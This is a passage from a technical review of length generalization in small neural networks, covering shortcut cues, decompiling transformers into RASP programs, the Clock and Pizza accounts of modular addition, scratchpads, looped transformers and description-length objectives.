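The result was reversed on a closely related task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again used one attention layer and others used both, but now the single-stage networks generalized better. The two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. They handled repeated numbers better, but not by enough to make up for these mistakes. In a third task, making change with the largest coin that fits, networks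 that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, though the two types were less distinct.

Whether a solution generalizes thus depends on which inputs it handles badly and whether those inputs become common at greater lengths, not on how many layers it uses. Even on sorting, single-stage networks failed only when they had one attention head per layer. In one comparison, all the networks with two heads per layer were single-stage, and all of them generalized to longer lists.

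Simplicity can also be measured by description length instead of the number of layers. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on the data. The general solution is often the simplest by this measure. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes a hand-built LSTM that correctly processed blocks of a's followed by equally many b's, for every block size up to 1,500. The best trained LSTM first failed at block size 73. The hand-built network minimized description length, but it did not minimize the usual training loss, even when penalties on large weights were added.

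Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from exact networks for six languages and let a search program modify them. With the usual penalties or none, the search moved away from the exact solutions. When it minimized description length, it kept them or replaced them with shorter networks that were close to exact. For nested brackets of two types, for example, it replaced an exact 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2% above the optimum.

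Ordinary training may also fail to find the solution with the shortest description, even when the objective rewards it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) compared two transformers on parity under an objective that penalizes description length. The one that started from hand-set weights needed about 870 bits and was right on all the longer test strings. The one that started from random weights also fit the training data perfectly, but it needed 2.8 million bits and was right on only 60% of the longer strings. The hand-set weights scored far better on the objective, so the failure was due to the optimizer rather than the objective.

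The sorting results therefore show that simpler solutions do not reliably generalize better when simplicity is measured by how much of the network a solution uses. Simpler solutions could still generalize better under other measures of simplicity. Description length is more promising for predicting which solutions generalize, but it is a poor guide to which solution a given run will reach.

### Underspecification and scale

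The sorting experiments demonstrate underspecification directly. Both types of network trained on identical data and reached near-zero loss, but removing one layer showed that they worked differently. Either the initial weights or the data order alone can decide which solution a network learns. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuning runs that differed only in data order learned two different ways to track rearrangements of objects, one of which usually generalized better to longer inputs.

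A larger network can represent more solutions that fit the data, so size alone shouldn't make repeated runs more likely to reach the same one. It will do so only if it also strengthens the preference for one solution, and the evidence for that is mixed. On addition, Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks succeeded more often, and on counting, the cluster of failing runs disappeared at the largest sizes. But Zhou, Alon and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in variation between 25 million and 268 million weights. One of their models with 5 million weights reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than the largest model. For tracking rearrangements, size also mattered little compared with architecture and initialization.

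In one experiment, repeated training runs differed more when the networks were larger. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit either of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training text also included statements to copy, and in one condition 90% of these had a structure that favored the correct rule. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%, so these networks followed a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned depended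 on the random seed.

Runs with different seeds can all reach the same wrong solution. In the sorting experiments, when the networks were wide enough, every run produced a single-stage network, the type that fails on longer lists. Adding a second head to each layer also made the runs consistent, but with solutions that generalized. Consistency across seeds is therefore evidence of a strong inductive bias, but finding out whether that bias favors the intended algorithm requires an input on which the intended algorithm and the shortcut give different outputs.

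## Reading the learned algorithm from the weights

Behavioral tests compare a network's answers with those a guessed procedure would give, but researchers can also examine the computation itself. Switching off a layer in the sorting networks, or the memory in He and Wu's machine, showed which part the answers depended on, but not what that part computed. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated whole networks into short programs that a person can read. They call this decompilation, the usual word for turning machine code back into source code.

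### From a network to a program

The networks were small transformers similar to GPT-2, with one to four layers. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, placed at random offsets so that training covered every position. The length test used inputs of 51 to 150 symbols. For each task, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues kept the network that did best on long inputs, and sometimes a few others for comparison.

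They first rewrite the network as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a single list of numbers at each position, which mixes information about symbols and positions. The program keeps this information in separate variables, starting with one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. An attention score in the first layer is a sum of four terms, which pair symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes a line of the program, with a table that shows, for example, how strongly a "b" attends to an "a". Each attention head produces new variables by taking weighted averages of the old ones, and later layers combine these in the same way.

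The translation is exact as long as a fixed factor can replace layer normalization, which rescales a transformer's activations between layers by a factor that depends on the input. The translation is also too long to read, because every path that information can take through the network has its own variable. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

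Most of these lines make no difference. To find out which, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace a connection's contribution with a constant and check whether the network's outputs change. They test all connections at once by training a gate on each one to keep the outputs close to the original while leaving as few gates open as possible. They then replace the remaining operations, where possible, with standard ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". They count a program as successful if it matches the network's predictions at every position that training scored, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols. For the most frequent symbol, both networks shrank to the same three lines: average the symbols over all positions with equal weight, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

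The 90% refers to a program's agreement with the network, not with the right answer. A program that reproduced a network's mistakes would also pass, so the method could in principle recover a shortcut.

### A program for nested brackets

One task used strings of brackets nested at most four deep. After each symbol, the network had to identify which symbols could come next. The extracted program has four lines.

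1. Average the symbols so far with equal weight, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker.
2. Apply a learned function to these shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the possible next symbols.
4. Allow every symbol with a positive score.

The function in line 2 allows a closing bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and allows the string to end if the counts are equal. It allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.

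Averages give proportions rather than counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals the share of a single bracket. After "(((()", the shares are 4/6 for opening brackets, 1/6 for closing brackets and 1/6 for the marker. The difference between the bracket shares is 3/6, which is less than four times the marker's share (4/6), so another opening bracket may follow. After "((((", the difference is 4/5, which equals four times the marker's share, so another opening bracket may not follow.

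This rule is correct at every length, which makes it an intended algorithm, but it also suggests that the network will have trouble with long strings. After *n* symbols, one bracket changes a share by 1/(*n* + 1), which is a sixth after five symbols and 1/151 after 150, so the function has to separate smaller and smaller differences. The network got every prediction right on 100% of strings of 51 to 100 symbols and on 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150. One would expect such a decline if the network applied the right rule with limited precision, although it could have other causes.

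The rule for line 2 is a human description of a learned function, which the paper illustrates on eleven sample inputs. Any claim that the function follows the same rule at length 10,000 is still an extrapolation.

Other programs confirmed earlier guesses about how transformers solve a task. For example, the program extracted from a network that copied strings without repeated symbols was the two-instruction induction-head program that theorists had proposed for that task.

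### When no program comes out

Eight algorithmic tasks had networks that generalized to longer inputs, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues could decompile a network for each. On the other three (parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), no network generalized and none could they decompile. Of 17 formal languages, 14 generalized, and nine of those yielded programs. The three that did not generalize yielded none. These are some of the results for formal languages, with the percentage of strings on which every prediction was right:

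| Language | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets up to 2 deep | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | yes |
| Brackets up to 3 deep | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | no |
| Brackets up to 4 deep | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | yes |
| Brackets up to 12 deep | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | yes |
| Last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | no |
| No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 100.0 | 97.6 | 88.3 | no |
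| Even length and an even number of 1s | 98.9 | 70.5 | 21.6 | no |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 68.1 | 9.5 | 2.3 | no |

A successful extraction is strong evidence about how a network works, because a few readable lines reproduce its behavior at up to three times the training length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest, on much weaker evidence, that failed extractions are also informative, and that networks that do not generalize rely on more entangled mechanisms.

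For five languages, the networks generalized but could not be decompiled into programs. These networks scored perfectly at every length, better than the networks for two of the bracket languages that did yield programs. Decompilation failed because a fixed factor could not replace the rescaling between layers. One of the five languages was brackets nested up to three deep, although depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs. Depth three alone is unlikely to require a different kind of solution, so the failure is probably better evidence of how that network used rescaling than of a shortcut.

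Some of the networks that failed both tests had not learned their task even at the training lengths. At those lengths, the parity network was right on 93.9% of inputs, the addition network on 50.0%, and the network for divisibility by three on 68.1%. The network for the language with odd runs missed the 90% cutoff for generalization by less than two points.

The test may also be circular, because the program has to match the network on long inputs. A network that does not generalize may behave erratically there, and no short program can match erratic behavior. To check this, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor above length 100, and required agreement only up to length 50. Three of the six became decompilable. In the other three, fixing the rescaling still reduced agreement to almost zero, so even their correct answers came from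 a computation that the method could not simplify. The programs for short inputs do not explain the failures on long ones, because they stop matching the network there.

### Two ways to track rearrangements

Researchers can also start from a list of candidate algorithms and work out what traces each would leave inside a network. Li, Guo and Andreas took this approach in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the current arrangement after every step.

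One test, called activation patching, uses two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement. The researchers run the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer they replace the activations at the first *t* positions with those from the original sequence. If the model then gives the original answer, those positions still held information about the first rearrangement at that layer. Another test, called probing, trains a simple classifier to read the current arrangement from the activations at each layer.

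This information would move one position per layer if a model applied one rearrangement per layer, but the distance would double with each layer if the model merged neighboring rearrangements in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas found the doubling pattern, and found no evidence that any model worked step by step or combined the whole sequence at once.

The models fell into two groups. One group used merging alone, which the paper calls the associative algorithm. The other group, the parity-associative models, first computed whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used merging to identify the right one among those left. In this group, the classifier could predict odd or even from early layers, and some early attention heads attended to the rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps, which a model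 has to count to get the parity. The associative models had no such heads.

The abrupt drop in accuracy past the training length differs between the two groups. In associative models, accuracy on the arrangement and accuracy on its parity fall below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stays accurate at longer lengths than the arrangement does, so within that range the wrong arrangements still have the right parity. Associative models also usually generalize better. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would therefore reveal the different cutoffs, but not that one model was still getting part of the computation right. After establishing the link between these accuracy curves and the models' internal traces, Li, Guo and Andreas used the curves to classify further models early in training, without waiting for the traces to develop.

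Parity is a real property of the arrangement at every length, and the parity step generalized better than the rest of the computation, so calling it a shortcut in the bad sense would be misleading. The merging of the remaining information is weaker, and the paper finds signs that it uses a brittle method that may rely on memorization. The paper also acknowledges that the traces are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so a different algorithm that moved information in the same way would pass the same tests.

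### One algorithm for modular addition, or two?

Researchers also disagree about when two networks count as using different algorithms. The main case is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder on division by 59. The task has only 3,481 possible input pairs and no length to vary, and many networks get every pair right.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks solve this task in at least two ways. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the answer at the resulting angle. This requires multiplication, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and attention can multiply. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which for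 angles *x* and *y* is

cos((*x* − *y*)/2) · (cos((*x* + *y*)/2), sin((*x* + *y*)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. That requires absolute values, which a feedforward layer computes easily, instead of products. The method fails for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the center, where all the lines meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

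Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that always gave both numbers equal attention with one that had ordinary attention. In the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. When they kept only its main circle, this network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. They used this contrast to build a measure called distance irrelevance, on which low values indicate Pizza. The equal-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Networks that mixed the two kinds of attention showed a transition from Pizza to Clock, with possible hybrids in between. Only about a third of all the one-layer networks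 arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that these are two algorithms. They analyzed together all the neurons that respond to the same circle. A typical neuron in the first hidden layer computes cos(*x* + φ) + cos(*y* + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

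(cos *x* + cos *y*) cos φ − (sin *x* + sin *y*) sin φ,

which depends only on the sum of the two points, or twice the Pizza midpoint. They found this pattern in the very network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of Clock, where two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. In 703 trained networks of each design, the shifts were also distributed very similarly with equal and with ordinary attention. They prove that if the shifts are equal the neurons encode the midpoint, and if they are independent the neurons keep the two numbers separate. In neither case do they form a Clock representation.

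The paper's own appendix shows that the two designs are not identical. The differences in the shifts were small but statistically significant, and the two older measures still tended to separate the designs, though neither did so every time. A few neurons in the ordinary networks also responded to the sum of the angles, as the Clock algorithm predicts. These results fit a continuum better than two separate types, and a pure Clock network may be rare.

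An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes a general strategy in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates, and a few circles together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, just as breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether the code uses a list or a queue.

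Researchers still distinguish between the two algorithms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, far above 0.6, the threshold below which a network counts as Pizza. But according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, such a value only indicates that the neurons' two shifts differ. Goodness of fit doesn't show which algorithm a network uses either, because functions designed for one algorithm explain 81% of the variance in an artificial example of the other.

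The useful level of description depends on what one wants to predict. An abstract description, on which all these networks do the same thing, doesn't explain why one of them is less reliable when its two inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle. For other purposes the abstract level is better. When Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds to find the most frequent symbol, pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program.

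### Where inspection and length tests disagree

Under He and Wu's result, a passed length test counts as proof only if we know what information the network uses to compute its output. Inspection can show this. For example, many of the extracted programs never use the position variable, so unfamiliar positions should not affect them.

Inspection can also show what success on long inputs depends on. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on a task of following a chain of relations between entities. One kind of network stored the current entity in a fixed place and used an internal signal of its progress to select the next relation. Replacing part of that signal at step 14 of 20 reduced accuracy at that step to 9.4%. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly treats an addition circuit in the language model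 Llama-3.1-8B as grounds for trusting the model on new sums, as long as the model keeps using that circuit.

But the two methods do not always agree. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten generalized on copying strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats, but only seven yielded programs. None generalized on deciding the majority in three interleaved strings, yet two yielded programs. Some of those may have narrowly missed the 90% cutoff, but a network that matches a short program can still fail the length test.

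The most interesting disagreement concerns the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This is the one-bit memory task in another form, since 0 and 1 overwrite the memory and 2 leaves it unchanged. The network was perfect up to length 150, but it yielded no program, and in theory C-RASP cannot express one. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues point out that they did not build a hard test set like the one on which transformers had previously failed at one-bit memory. The length test may therefore have missed a flaw, in which case the failed extraction was a useful warning. Or the rescaling between layers may have prevented the extraction, as it probably did for brackets up to three deep. Testing the network on strings of at most 50 symbols, almost all of them 2s, would help decide between these explanations.

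## Experiments that plant a shortcut or change which solution is learned

Researchers can plant a known shortcut in the training data and check whether the network learns it, rather than work back from a trained network's weights to an unknown procedure. They choose an input feature that reveals the answer during training, then break the link between the feature and the answer in the test. If the network relied on that feature, they can predict each of its wrong answers.

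### Cues that are always right in training

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* planted cues in arithmetic modulo 10, where only the last digit of each result is kept. A network evaluates nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and writes a trace of every function call and the value it returns, which in this example are 4, 6 and 7. The paper compares two ways of training the same six-layer transformer on the same expressions. The whole-trace network reads everything it has written so far. The fresh-context network starts a new context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer, so at the final addition it can read the two numbers but not the steps that produced them.

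In one of six constructions, every expression has the form *z*⁴ + *y*, where *z* is the result of a long subcalculation. In training, the experimenters choose *y* so that the answer is always *z*. If *z* is 3, *z*⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, so *y* is 2 and the answer is 3. The whole-trace network can skip the final sum and copy *z*. The fresh-context network cannot copy *z* because it receives only the last digit of *z*⁴, which is 1 whether *z* is 1, 3, 7 or 9. In the test, the experimenters draw a new *y*, and copying gives the wrong answer.

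While the cues held, the whole-trace networks got at least 99.7% of new expressions right in every construction. These are the results, in percent, on 300 expressions per construction after the experimenters had broken the link:

| Cue | Fresh context: correct | Whole trace: correct | Whole trace: answer matches cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deep subcalculation | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Number hidden in an intermediate call | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
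| Sum of the first three returned values | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of the last three returned values | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions where a call returned 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer stands at an even position | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

In the first five constructions the answer is a digit, so a network that guessed would match the cue about 10% of the time. Match rates of 70% to 99% are strong evidence that the networks used the cue or something very close to it. In the last construction the answer is yes or no, so every wrong answer matches the cue, and the 90.3% match rate follows directly from the 9.7% accuracy. That accuracy is still informative, because guessing would give 50%.

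The paper also reports an ordinary length test, which is harder to interpret. After training on traces of up to 595 tokens, the whole-trace network was right on 79.0% of traces up to a quarter longer and on 10.6% of traces two to two and a half times as long. The fresh-context network still scored 98.6% on the longer group. But both networks used a separate learned vector for each position. Long traces included positions that the whole-trace network had never been trained on, while the fresh-context network's contexts mostly stayed within the 115 tokens covered in its training. Untrained positions could therefore have caused the drop in accuracy without any shortcut. The planted cues avoid this problem because the test expressions are built from the same kinds of subcalculation as the training ones.

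None of these experiments led a whole-trace network to stop using a cue, and fresh contexts work by hiding the cue. The paper left out variants in which the number passed to the final step uniquely identified *z*, because the fresh-context network could then learn the same shortcut. Fresh contexts therefore don't make a network learn the true rule when a shortcut is available, and the designer must know which part of the text matters.

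The paper also proves a result that could help detect such shortcuts by testing pieces of training examples on their own. Suppose a learner's rule fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the learner gets at least one subproblem right inside its training trace but wrong when it stands alone.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) planted cues that were not always right. Each input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network has to decide whether their sum is odd. The cue is whether the largest number is odd. They varied how often the cue was right in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 examples in which it was always wrong.

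One-layer networks trained with a cue that was right 70% or 90% of the time scored an average of between 1% and 20% on this test, where guessing would give 50%, and at least 90% on examples where the cue was right. Accuracy near zero is more informative than accuracy at chance, because a network can be wrong this consistently only if its output depends on the cue or something correlated with it. When a transformer's accuracy falls to chance on long parity strings, we learn only that its output no longer depends on the right answer, which any of the three explanations of failure could explain.

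Chou and Hoang trained 30 networks with two layers and two heads per layer at each level of cue accuracy. They counted a run as a success if it got all 2,048 test examples right at any check during training. The success rate rose from 0% when the cue was right half the time to 43% at 70% accuracy and 77% at 90%. For networks with one layer and one head, it fell from 33% to 7% to 0% over the same levels.

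The proposed explanation is that once a network gets most examples right by using a reliable cue, those examples produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate the updates. In two-layer networks trained with a 90% cue, the exceptions' gradient at the end of training was about 17 times that of the other examples. With a 50% cue, the two were about equal. But the ratio was also nearly 9 in the one-layer networks, none of which succeeded, so a large gradient from the exceptions is not enough for success. Chou and Hoang describe the evidence as correlational.

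Another possible explanation is that the networks that failed when the cue was right half the time found the true rule too hard to learn, since no single number in the list gives any hint of whether the sum is odd. They cannot have failed by following the cue, because it carries no information at that rate. With a 90% cue, training rewards networks for working out whether individual numbers are odd, which the true rule also requires. A version of the task with remainders on division by three fits both explanations. The cue in that version was the first number's remainder, which matches the answer a third of the time by chance. Two-layer networks succeeded in 0% of runs at that rate, in 90% when the cue was right half the time, and in 93% when it was right only 15% of the time.

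With stronger weight decay and the 90% cue, 21 of 30 two-layer networks reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying on the cue.

In the expression experiments, following the cue produced no training errors, so the data left open which rule the network would learn. In this study, the exceptions contradicted the cue, so a network that kept following it got them wrong. All the inputs had five numbers, so the study provides no direct evidence about length generalization, but it shows that a network can learn a cue first and the true rule later.

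### Scratchpads that copy and edit

Other experiments change the data, the network or the training objective so that networks handle longer inputs. One example is changing the size of the initial weights, which affected the solution the sorting networks learned. A change that works can indicate what went wrong before. But if the change supplies the algorithm, its success is weak evidence about what networks would learn without it.

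*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scratchpad format for any algorithm. The format imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each step copies the previous step with a few small edits. To add 4324 and 139, the network first replaces the last digits, 4 and 9, with letters that mark them as current, and notes a carry of 1 and a result so far of 3. In the next step it drops those digits, marks the 2 and the 3, and notes a carry of 0 and a result so far of 63. It continues until it reaches 4463.

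After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network got 98% of 100-digit sums entirely right, and 97% of products of a 100-digit and a 3-digit number. Results varied between seeds at greater lengths. Hou and colleagues attribute the success to combining the scratchpad with a positional encoding already known to help with copying. This encoding limits some attention heads to the nearest few symbols and gives the others no position signal. The network also reads only the latest 500 symbols, as in training, so a longer sum adds steps without adding unfamiliar positions.

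These results are consistent with two explanations of the earlier failures: unfamiliar positions and the lack of a procedure that works at every length. The experiment does not fully separate them. The designers supplied the addition algorithm, and the network learned to copy text and process one column at a time. Hou and colleagues also trained networks on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly at two to three times the training length, but the test covered only one step at a time, so it did not measure how errors build up over a whole computation.

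Writing out steps does not by itself prevent shortcuts. The whole-trace networks in the planted-cue experiments were also trained on complete and correct steps, and they still copied the answer from elsewhere in the trace. The Turing-machine format leaves less to copy from, because it drops digits after use and old steps fall outside the 500-symbol window.

### Training alongside a longer task

Training on longer related tasks helped some networks extend addition from 16 to 32 digits. *Extrapolation by Association* reports the same effect for string tasks and for finding paths through mazes. The effect was strongest when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

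In a control experiment where the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. These networks had also trained on 32-digit inputs in the same format, so unfamiliar positions cannot fully explain the failure. In networks that did generalize, addition and the related arithmetic task tended to use the same attention heads, and this overlap rose and fell with accuracy on longer sums during training.

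In one version, the companion tasks covered nearly all of the long computation. One was to add each pair of digits without carrying, and the other was to mark where carries arrive. Adding the two outputs digit by digit, modulo 10, gives the full sum, so the network only had to extend this last step beyond 16 digits. Subtraction also worked as a companion task, even though it does not contain the answer in this way.

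Accuracy stayed low on sums longer than 32 digits, the maximum length in the companion task. The networks could add longer numbers than before, but they had not learned a procedure that works at every length. The paper also found that a small pretrained language model generalized to longer sums after more pretraining, even without a companion task.

### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer repeats a step internally instead of writing out each repetition on a scratchpad. *Beyond the Training Horizon* studied two looped designs without positional encoding on inputs of up to 12 symbols. The designers built in the repetition, and the networks had to learn the step to repeat from final answers alone.

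The two designs learned different steps for following relations between entities. The network described earlier keeps the current entity in a fixed place, like a register. In the other, each intermediate entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, and the next position uses it on a later pass.

Both mechanisms continued to work beyond the training length but failed on much longer inputs. On inputs of length 30, the register network found the right next entity only 5.5% of the time at steps 12 to 19. When the researchers replaced the register's contents with those from a run on a length-20 version of the same input, accuracy at these steps rose to 83.6%. The weights and the relations had not changed, so the network could still perform the step but no longer had a usable state to apply it to. This is good evidence that the network failed because it executed its procedure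 imprecisely, rather than because it had learned the wrong one.

The networks rarely recovered from an error, and their internal states became less reliable further along the chain.

The relay network also gives a reason for caution about reading values from activations, because a value can be present without being available to the next step. After additional passes, the researchers could still identify an entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the network's score for computing the next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single fixed direction to the activations brought the score back to 0.698.

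Networks that generalized did not always go through the expected steps. In another task, each step multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder on division by a fixed modulus. With modulus 50, the register design succeeded on longer inputs, but the researchers could recover the early running values only weakly. The network may not have needed them. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, preserves only the value's remainder on division by 5. A network that discards only information that later steps would erase anyway is still right at every length, so this kind of shortcut is harmless. With a prime modulus, where multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, the register design generalized for modulus 11 but not for 19 or 29.

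### Discrete states

If small errors in a continuous state accumulate, rounding the state after every step should help. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tests this on insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left past every larger one.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos first examined a standard network trained on insertion sort's intermediate states as well as the sorted list. It largely failed to learn the intermediate states. When they applied its output stage early, half of 64 lists of 16 numbers came out sorted at step 4, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. They call this a shortcut. It is evidence that the network did not follow insertion sort, but the network may have learned one of the many other procedures that sort lists of every length correctly.

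Their own network arranges the numbers in a chain and gives each position one of six roles, such as "the number being inserted". After each step, it rounds its internal state to one of these roles. It trained only on lists of 16 numbers but correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers.

Here the designers supplied almost the whole algorithm. They defined the roles, allowed numbers to move only between neighbors, gave the network the result of every comparison, and trained it on the correct roles and values after each step. The network had to learn only how roles and comparisons determine the next swap and the next roles. It still needed another training signal, which told it whether the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. Rounding alone was therefore not enough. The experiment also doesn't show how much rounding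 contributed, because the version without the extra signal still used rounding. He and Wu's comparison of exact and blended memory lookups is better evidence that discreteness matters.

### Rewarding short descriptions

Lan et al. and Abudy et al. attribute length generalization failures to the training objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir compared an exact, hand-built LSTM with a trained one, the best of 3,360 training configurations. The trained LSTM had been trained on blocks of up to 21 a's and b's, and it failed when its count drifted and it began to accept strings with one b too few. Both networks had a loss of 0.358 on the training data, to three digits, so the objective favored the exact network little, if at all.

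Standard penalties on large weights made the problem worse by favoring the trained network over the exact one. With a mild penalty on squared weights, the lowest value of the objective was about 37,200 near the exact network and about 42 near the trained network. The exact network uses weights of 127 or more to force its internal gates fully open or shut, which keeps the count from leaking. Smaller weights might have been enough and would have narrowed the gap, but the penalty still works against the precision that counting requires. In this case the evidence suggests that the trained network executes the counting algorithm imprecisely and that the objective does nothing to correct this.

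Description length penalizes the information in a network's weights instead of their size. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and penalize the digits of its numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 gets a small penalty because it equals 1/10, while 0.02234 is smaller but gets a larger penalty because it equals 1117/50,000. The total description length was 3,920 for the exact network and 5,880 for the trained one.

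Abudy and colleagues took networks that solved three simple languages exactly and trained them further with gradient descent. All the standard objectives moved the networks away from the exact solution, but usually not far. Without a regularization penalty, the gap between the test loss and its optimum grew by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The largest change, from 0.8% to 5.0% above the optimum, occurred with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

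They could not run the same test with description length because it jumps when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The search they used, described earlier, had the exact network in its starting population and could also use special functions from the hand-built networks, such as the remainder on division by 3. These experiments therefore show that searching with this objective tends to keep a correct solution, but they don't show that training would find one. For the bracket languages, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200, so those results are not evidence of length generalization. The tests on the two languages made of equal blocks did measure length generalization, with block sizes up to 1,000 beyond the largest in training.

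Some evidence suggests that a search can find correct networks too. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks using a description-length score on several counting languages and on addition. The networks were simple enough that the researchers could prove them correct on inputs of any length, which no length test can establish. But according to Abudy and colleagues, that search failed on nested brackets of two types. Gradient descent also has difficulty with such objectives, as Shaw and colleagues found when they trained a transformer on parity from random weights.

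A preference for short descriptions also helps only if the training data make the wrong rule long. A list of the training strings grows with the data, so a general rule eventually becomes shorter than the list. In the experiments of Abudy and colleagues, the exact network for equal blocks of a's and b's takes only 139 bits. But if a planted cue is right in every training example, the rule that copies it does not get longer with more such examples. If copying the cue takes fewer bits than computing the answer, the shortcut is the shortest rule that fits the data, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out. Adding examples in which the cue is wrong would change this.

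## Length failures in pretrained language models

In nearly all the experiments so far, a network learned one task from data that the experimenters had generated, so they knew the length of the longest training input. A language model learns from broad text, which may contain long examples of tasks such as parity or addition. The model may also learn general skills from that text, such as copying, that a small network has to learn from scratch. Pretraining could therefore remove the failures found in small networks, or only move them to greater lengths.

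### Fine-tuning and prompting in 2022

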